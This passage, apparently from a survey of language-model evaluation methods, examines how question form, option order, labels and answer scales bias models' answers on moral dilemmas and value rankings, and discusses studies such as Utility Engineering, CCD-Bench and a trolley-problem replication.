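An average form effect depends on the dilemmas as well as the model. To show how, Huang measured each model's stance with ratings instead of yes/no answers. Huang typically asked how morally acceptable a course of action was on a scale from 0 to 10, but some questions used a scale up to 100, reversed the scale or changed the wording. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the alternative, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model rates the two courses 0.7 and 0.5, θ is 0.2.

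The form of a question also affects ratings. On a scale from −1 to +1, the stance varied by about 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent rating questions, depending on the model. For the median configuration, about 90% of that variation came from the form of the question and 10% from chance differences between repeats. The variation is still far smaller than the largest yes–no effects, so the ratings are a usable reference.

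Huang then fitted this curve to the yes/no answers:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The sign is plus when "yes" (or the first-printed option) stands for the cost–benefit course, and minus otherwise. The form's pull is m, in the same units as the stance, and s sets the width of the transition. A slight preference in the ratings makes the choice nearly certain when s is small but leaves it close to even when s is large.

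Suppose m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, which is a pull towards "no" as large as a stance of 0.2.

| Stance θ | Course chosen when "yes" stands for it | Course chosen when "no" stands for it | Form effect b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% | −0.46 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 88% | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 97% | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 99% | −0.04 |

The same pull decides the answer in nearly half the cases at a tie, but it has little effect at a stance of 0.8, where both probabilities are already close to 100%. For this model, a tester would report a form effect of −0.04 using one-sided dilemmas and −0.46 using evenly balanced ones.

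A small average can therefore mean that form has little pull on a model, or only that the questions were easy for it. Huang's results include both kinds, and one that can't be classified:

- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a fitted word pull of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Since 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near its tie, a large pull would probably have shown.
- Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. The curve attributes its small effects to easy questions, with a substantial pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first-printed option.
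- Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03, so it switched from one course to the other within a very narrow range of stances. Almost no dilemma fell inside that range, and the data can't say how large the pull is.

If m and s describe the model, they should predict its answers to new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten more. Using only the new ratings and the old values of m and s, the curve predicted an average word effect of −0.44 and a position effect of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The position effect had also hardly changed from the first set, so reusing the old average would have predicted it better than the curve did. The curve explains why near-ties are vulnerable, but there is little evidence yet that it can predict a model's answer to a particular question.

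### Why s is not the temperature

Temperature and s both control how sharply a preference turns into a choice. Temperature applies only when the program samples a token, while s describes how large a difference in logits the model produces, before sampling, for a given difference in its own ratings.

The value of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the models in the study. Leaving aside any form effect, a model that rates one course 0.1 higher than the other would choose it 97% of the time at the smallest s and 53% of the time at the largest. Sampling temperature can't explain this difference, because every model ran at temperature 1.

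Huang ran a more direct check on two open-weight models, from Qwen and Nvidia, whose logits were available. The share of each answer in the samples matched what the logits implied at a temperature of about 1 (1.00 for Nvidia's model and 0.90 for Qwen's), while s was between 0.27 and 0.30. Switching on reasoning at the same temperature setting cut s to 0.13 for Nvidia's model and 0.15 for Qwen's, which means the same difference in ratings produced a logit gap about twice as large after reasoning.

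Changing the temperature still changes the fitted curve, because the width in the formula becomes s × T at temperature T. Values of s from different studies are comparable only if the studies sampled at the same temperature.

### What reasoning repaired

A model may not reason even when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. The "no reasoning" and "low reasoning" conditions in a comparison may therefore be nearly identical.

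When the models reasoned at length, the largest effects shrank. The combined yes–no effect moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 (from −0.91 to roughly −0.2), 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5.

Maximum reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.6's position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but Huang found no clear change in its tendency to favour the word "no". Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the others, so changes to the service may have affected the comparison. The software also failed at first to read many of the answers because the model had put them in bold with a full stop, but reading them more leniently led to the same conclusion.

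The combined effect can also hide a change. Luna's combined effect stayed at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 as Huang raised the reasoning setting from none to low to high, while its affirmative pull with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. GPT-5.4-mini's combined effect rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one. So reasoning usually helps where a model has a strong pull towards a word, but a tester would need to measure each effect again at each setting.

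### Printing "No or Yes" in the trolley problem

A March 2026 study shows how the form of a yes/no question can affect a claim about how reasoning changes moral choices. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had asked two OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 41.5% of replies, and the reasoning model o1-mini in 99.2%. Every prompt included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and the words "Yes or No".

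In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four models, changing one feature of the prompt at a time and collecting 100 answers to each version. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
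| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 |

Reversing the order of the printed answers made little difference to three of the models. With 100 answers, a change of 8 points could be chance. Only GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers, clearly changed its answers.

On the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group means pushing a man to his death, the order of the options changed how often o3-mini refused to answer but not how often it said yes. With "Yes or No", it refused in 86% of replies, said no in 12% and said yes in 2%. With "No or Yes", it refused in 52%, said no in 46% and again said yes in 2%. A tester who discarded the refusals would report that the share of yes answers had dropped from 14% to 4%.

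The wording had a much larger effect. When the prompt asked what the user should do, GPT-4o mostly refused or avoided an answer, and Himmelreich attributes this to safety training triggered by the request for advice. GPT-4o said yes almost every time when asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, or when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it. Himmelreich concludes that all four models share a utilitarian default on the trolley problem and that refusals had hidden it in GPT-4o.

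Using "permissible" also changes the question's meaning, however, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers on the footbridge case may reflect that difference. It said yes to pushing the man in 92% of replies when asked whether this was permissible, but in at most 7% of replies to the other versions. The description of the scenario is better evidence for a hidden preference in GPT-4o, because the description kept the original "should".

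The test also can't distinguish a preference for pulling the lever from a preference for saying yes, because "yes" meant pulling the lever in all four main versions of the prompt. In an extra version, Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", and GPT-4o-mini still answered "Yes". Its 100% result may therefore reflect a tendency to choose that word or to affirm, rather than a view about trolleys. GPT-4o almost always said no to pushing the man, so it doesn't simply say yes regardless of the question.

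With the same prompt and the same version of the model, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley question in 30% of replies on March 5 and 14% on March 14. Himmelreich suspects that the safety filters around the model changed, but could not check.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

A tester can avoid bias toward "yes", "A" or the first option by not giving the model a list of answers to pick from. Huang showed each model the dilemma and the two courses of action, then told it that it had to choose and say in its own words what it would do. A second model, the judge, recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it hadn't clearly chosen one.

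Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. Judges from two model families both found a definite choice in 97.5% of the replies. The two families agreed on 99.3% of those that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had chosen a course, not which one it had chosen.

Model judges can also be affected by the position and labels of their options, so Huang reversed the order of the judge's options in 2,257 cases and gave them neutral labels in 1,123. No choice changed, probably because reporting a clearly stated decision is too easy a task for order or labels to matter much. Huang also checked 120 difficult replies by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. He nearly always agreed with the judges about which course a reply favoured. On whether the reply had made a choice, he agreed with one family of judges on only 88% of replies and with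 the other on 78%.

For each configuration, Huang compared the stance in the free-text replies with the ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and it was the same between the free text and the stance from the balanced yes/no questions. Because these three ways of asking are quite different, the agreement is good evidence that the models order the dilemmas in a stable way. It is weaker evidence about any one dilemma, because a correlation doesn't change if every reply shifts by the same amount towards the same course. A model could favour the moral rule more often in free text than in its ratings, and the correlation could still be 0.87.

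*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger and colleagues (2024) made an earlier case for unforced answers, and Himmelreich cites its warning that open-ended prompts may bring out different answers from forced ones. Huang's method removes the printed answers, but the prompt still tells the model to decide between two courses of action. The 97.5% therefore shows that the models can follow that instruction, not that they would take a side if a user simply described the problem. In the trolley test, GPT-4o avoided a clear answer in nearly half of its replies even though the prompt asked for only yes or no and a number.

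The models may also have committed to an answer more easily because the dilemmas were familiar. Huang took them from published psychology studies, several are based on historical events, and he considers it plausible that the models saw them in training. This matters less when comparing two forms of the same dilemma, because the story is equally familiar in both. But a model trained on a lot of text about assisted suicide or the killing of tyrants may already favor one answer when it responds in free text, whereas a new dilemma would leave it more evenly split between the options.

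## Rankings of values built from paired choices

MoralChoice treats each dilemma separately. Other studies place many outcomes on one scale to estimate how much more a model values one than another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They reported that larger models had more coherent values and that some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

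### From paired choices to a scale

Mazeika and colleagues gave the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and had it answer with the letter of the one it preferred. They asked about each selected pair in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1, and pooled the answers. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of the pairs. After a random first batch, a program mostly picked pairs of outcomes with similar estimated values. This reduced the number of questions needed but filled the data with near-ties, where the form of the prompt matters most.

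The next step is to fit a model of noisy choice. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It treats each choice as a draw from two bell curves, with the higher draw winning:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative, has one score per outcome, and the first outcome's score minus the second's is the log-odds of choosing the first over the second.

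Suppose an imaginary model compares a horse, a kayak and a parrot, with ten answers in each order.

| Pair | First-named outcome printed first | First-named outcome printed second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or kayak | horse 10 times | horse 7 times | 85% horse |
| Horse or parrot | horse 10 times | horse 9 times | 95% horse |
| Kayak or parrot | kayak 10 times | kayak 0 times | 50% kayak |

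The model always picks whichever of the kayak and the parrot is listed first, so that pair enters the fit as 50/50. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the parrot's score to 0. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then 0.17 for the kayak and 2.29 for the horse. They predict that the model will choose the horse over the kayak 89% of the time, the horse over the parrot 91% of the time, and the kayak over the parrot 54% of the time. These predictions don't fit the data exactly because no three scores can. The kayak scores slightly higher than the parrot only because it did better against the horse.

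### Does an order-dependent answer mean indifference?

When neither option in a pair was clearly preferred, GPT-4o often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to express indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders, and that averaging over the two orders correctly turns these answers into a 50/50 preference.

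A forced choice has no answer that means "equal". As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, an indifferent model could give each label half the probability, but a single-letter answer can't show that. Models don't express ties through other words either. When *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked for a number, Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

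Mazeika and colleagues also show that a model may choose by letter where we would expect it to be indifferent between the options. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

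However, an ordinary pull toward the first slot would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model values a car at exactly $4,000 and prefers money to the car by 6 × ln(amount/$4,000) logits. If the first slot adds 4 logits, the model at temperature zero will answer "A" in both orders for any amount from about $2,050 to $7,800. At $3,000, it prefers the car by 1.7 logits and, without the pull, would choose it 85% of the time at temperature 1.

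A model with coherent preferences can't be indifferent between the car and every amount in the range. If $3,000 and $7,000 were each exactly as good as the car, they would be equally good. An answer that changes with the order of the options shows that the model's preference is weaker than the pull of position, but the preference could still be well above zero.

The better predictions show that order-dependent answers are better treated as close to 50/50 than as firm preferences. They don't show why the answers depend on order, because averaging cancels a constant pull toward one slot whatever its cause. To tell a tie from a small preference, the tester needs the log-odds from both orders. The table shows two possible explanations for the kayak and parrot answers.

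| Explanation | Log-odds of kayak, printed first | Log-odds of kayak, printed second | Preference (half the sum) | Slot pull (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real tie | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| A preference for the kayak | +5 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

If each model answers ten times in each order, the chance that all twenty answers go to the first slot is 70% for the first model and 58% for the second. Counts this small can hardly distinguish the two models, even though the second would choose the kayak 73% of the time without the pull toward the first slot.

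Log-odds could also test whether a model has learned to use "A" to signal indifference. If it has, the pull toward "A" should be large on near-ties and small or absent on pairs where the preference is strong. An ordinary bias should be about the same on both. A tester without access to the logits can vary the amount of money instead. In the car example, the model switches to the money at about $2,050 when the money comes first and at $7,800 when it comes second. The geometric mean is $4,000, the car's true value to the model.

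Treating small preferences as ties distorts the distances between scores more than their order, and exchange rates between lives depend on those distances. The horse, kayak and parrot counts are what we would expect, after rounding, from a model with true scores of 6, 1 and 0 and a slot pull of 4. The fitted scores of 2.29, 0.17 and 0 keep the order, but they put the horse about thirteen times as far above the parrot as the kayak is, instead of six times.

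Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across changes to the language, punctuation, question wording and option labels. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but the list includes outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, so the correlation could be high even if outcomes with similar utilities changed order.

### Adding a neutral option

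Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of letting GPT-4o declare a tie. They asked how strongly it preferred saving a person from one country over a person from another, using the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other omitted that option. They asked about every pair in both orders at temperature 1 and averaged three runs.

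On a five-point answer scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50 on a range from 0 to 1. On a four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these result largely from how the question is asked.

A constant preference for one option position can't explain the four-point ranking, because each country was Option A as often as Option B. Unless the differences were sampling noise, something about the countries affected the choices. But the four-point scale exaggerates slight preferences, because even its mildest answers count as 0.33 and 0.67, each 0.17 from the midpoint of 0.5.

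The five-point result has a weakness too. "No preference" was always number 3, even when the countries were swapped, so a model that answered "3" to everything would produce the same scores. All the comparisons were one life against one, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates from different numbers of lives. A question with an obvious answer, such as ten lives against one, would have shown whether GPT-4o chose a number other than 3 when it had a reason to.

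The two studies may therefore both be right about GPT-4o. It may treat lives as equal when the format allows it, and follow a slight leaning when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright. Which result matters more depends on whether the system using the model accepts ties.

Other changes of format also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and either reversed the response scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

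An "equal" option lets a tester separate declared ties from answers decided by option position, but the tester must then decide how to count the ties. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two options to moral dilemmas, "Equal" and "Depends", leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports how often they occur. If a model answers "Equal" in 90 of 100 comparisons, favours honesty in nine and loyalty in one, honesty scores 90% when ties are left out and 54% when each tie counts as half a win for each side. The first figure describes only the few dilemmas on which the model took a side, and these may differ from model to model. Models can also choose the new options because of their labels, because they come at the end of the list or because they seem safe.

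### Do moral choices form a ranking?

Choices fit a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if X is judged worse than Y and Y worse than Z, then X must also be judged worse than Z. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests this with one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying exam answers. Each wrong violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity. They switched off reasoning and read the answer probabilities directly, so there was no sampling noise.

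They asked about every pair in both orders but, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, did not average the orders first. Each order counted as a separate set of 21 choices, which gave 60 sets in all:

- In 36 sets, the likelier answers fitted a single ranking.
- In 8 of these, the model also followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one consistent ranking at random for each choice.

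The first figure is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. But the rankings were rarely stable. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the places where transitivity failed. In 8 of the 30, the choices formed a ranking in only one of the two orders. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

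Some rankings nearly reversed when the two situations in each pair were swapped. Violations of physical care were among the two worst in 28 of the 36 rankings, and all eight exceptions came from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok in the swapped order. A strong preference for one position could cause this. If the prompts listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always chose Situation 1 would produce that sequence as a perfectly consistent ranking, and the opposite ranking after the swap. So a model can pass the transitivity test in each order without responding to the content. An error in matching the swapped answers to the violations would produce a similar pattern, and others could check for one using the published probabilities.

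The mixture test is very strict when the probabilities contain no sampling noise. If a model judges X worse than Y with probability 0.99, and Y worse than Z with probability 0.99, then any mixture of rankings that fits those values must put X worse than Z with probability at least 0.98. A model with a value of 0.97 fails the test, although it is almost perfectly consistent. Many of the 47 failures could be this small.

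When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. They call this an artefact of averaging and say the pooled rankings matched no individual set. But in their results, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders. Pooling may also have cancelled a slot pull, but the pooled figures can't show this because they combine different wrongs as well as different orders.

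### How near-ties produce cycles

A model with a stable scale can still give answers that form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Suppose three outcomes have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a tester records one answer per pair at temperature 1. The answers form a cycle 25% of the time, as often as coin tosses would. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, they form one only 0.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, but this partly reflects how far apart the outcomes on their list were.

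A pull toward one answer position can produce a cycle in paired choices without any randomness. For example, a model could give wrongness scores of 0 to graffiti, 0.9 to copying in an exam and 1.8 to throwing rocks at cows, with a pull of 1 toward whichever option is listed first.

| Pair | Worse, in the order shown | Worse, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti, copying | graffiti (by 0.1) | copying (by 1.9) |
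| Copying, rocks | copying (by 0.1) | rocks (by 1.9) |
| Graffiti, rocks | rocks (by 0.8) | rocks (by 2.8) |

In the order shown, the model picks graffiti as worse than copying, copying as worse than throwing rocks, and throwing rocks as worse than graffiti. When the order is reversed, the same model gives its true ranking.

Near-ties and a constant preference for one answer position probably don't explain every cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. They used both option orders, four wordings and random labels. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were larger than a single ranking with independent noise could produce. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather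 than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The inconsistencies remained when each wording and order was analysed separately. This alone doesn't rule out a bias towards one answer position, since the cycle in the table occurs within one order. But a constant bias would cancel out in the data pooled across orders, and those were inconsistent too. To explain that, the bias would have to vary from pair to pair.

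Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a language model's choices combine several consistent rankings. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The number of rankings needed on the driving dilemmas ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though their method was less reliable with five. Few sets fitted a mixture of rankings in the moral-principles test, but that test required an almost exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues compared predictions and allowed for some random choices.

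### Does balancing ten positions remove the position effect?

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten pieces of advice, each written to reflect the values of a different group of cultures. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, too many to test, so they used a Latin square, in which each option appears equally often in each position. The models chose the Nordic advice most often, in 20.2% of cases on average, and the Eastern European advice least often, in 5.6%.

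The positions were almost perfectly balanced, but the models still favoured the first. If position made no difference, each position would account for 10% of the selections of each group's advice. The first position accounted for more than 10% for nine of the ten groups, and for as much as 15.6% for Confucian Asia. The Nordic advice was chosen most often when it was listed fourth.

Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was between 0.051 and 0.088 for every group, below the usual threshold of 0.10. With ten positions, however, a fairly large bias can fall below that threshold. If the first position received 19% of the selections and each of the others 9%, V would be exactly 0.10.

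The effect was largest for advice that the models rarely chose. They chose the Eastern European advice about 8.7% of the time when it came first and 3.6% when it came eighth, as calculated from the reported counts. These figures combine all 17 models, so opposite preferences in different models could have partly cancelled out.

Balancing therefore spreads the position effect evenly across the groups without making the models less sensitive to position. Position alone can't explain the main finding, because every group benefits from the first position equally often and none could reach 20.2% that way. As with two options, a balanced position effect also tends to pull the shares toward an even split, here 10%. But each model saw each dilemma in only one order, so the results can't show which pieces of advice it would have chosen regardless of position.
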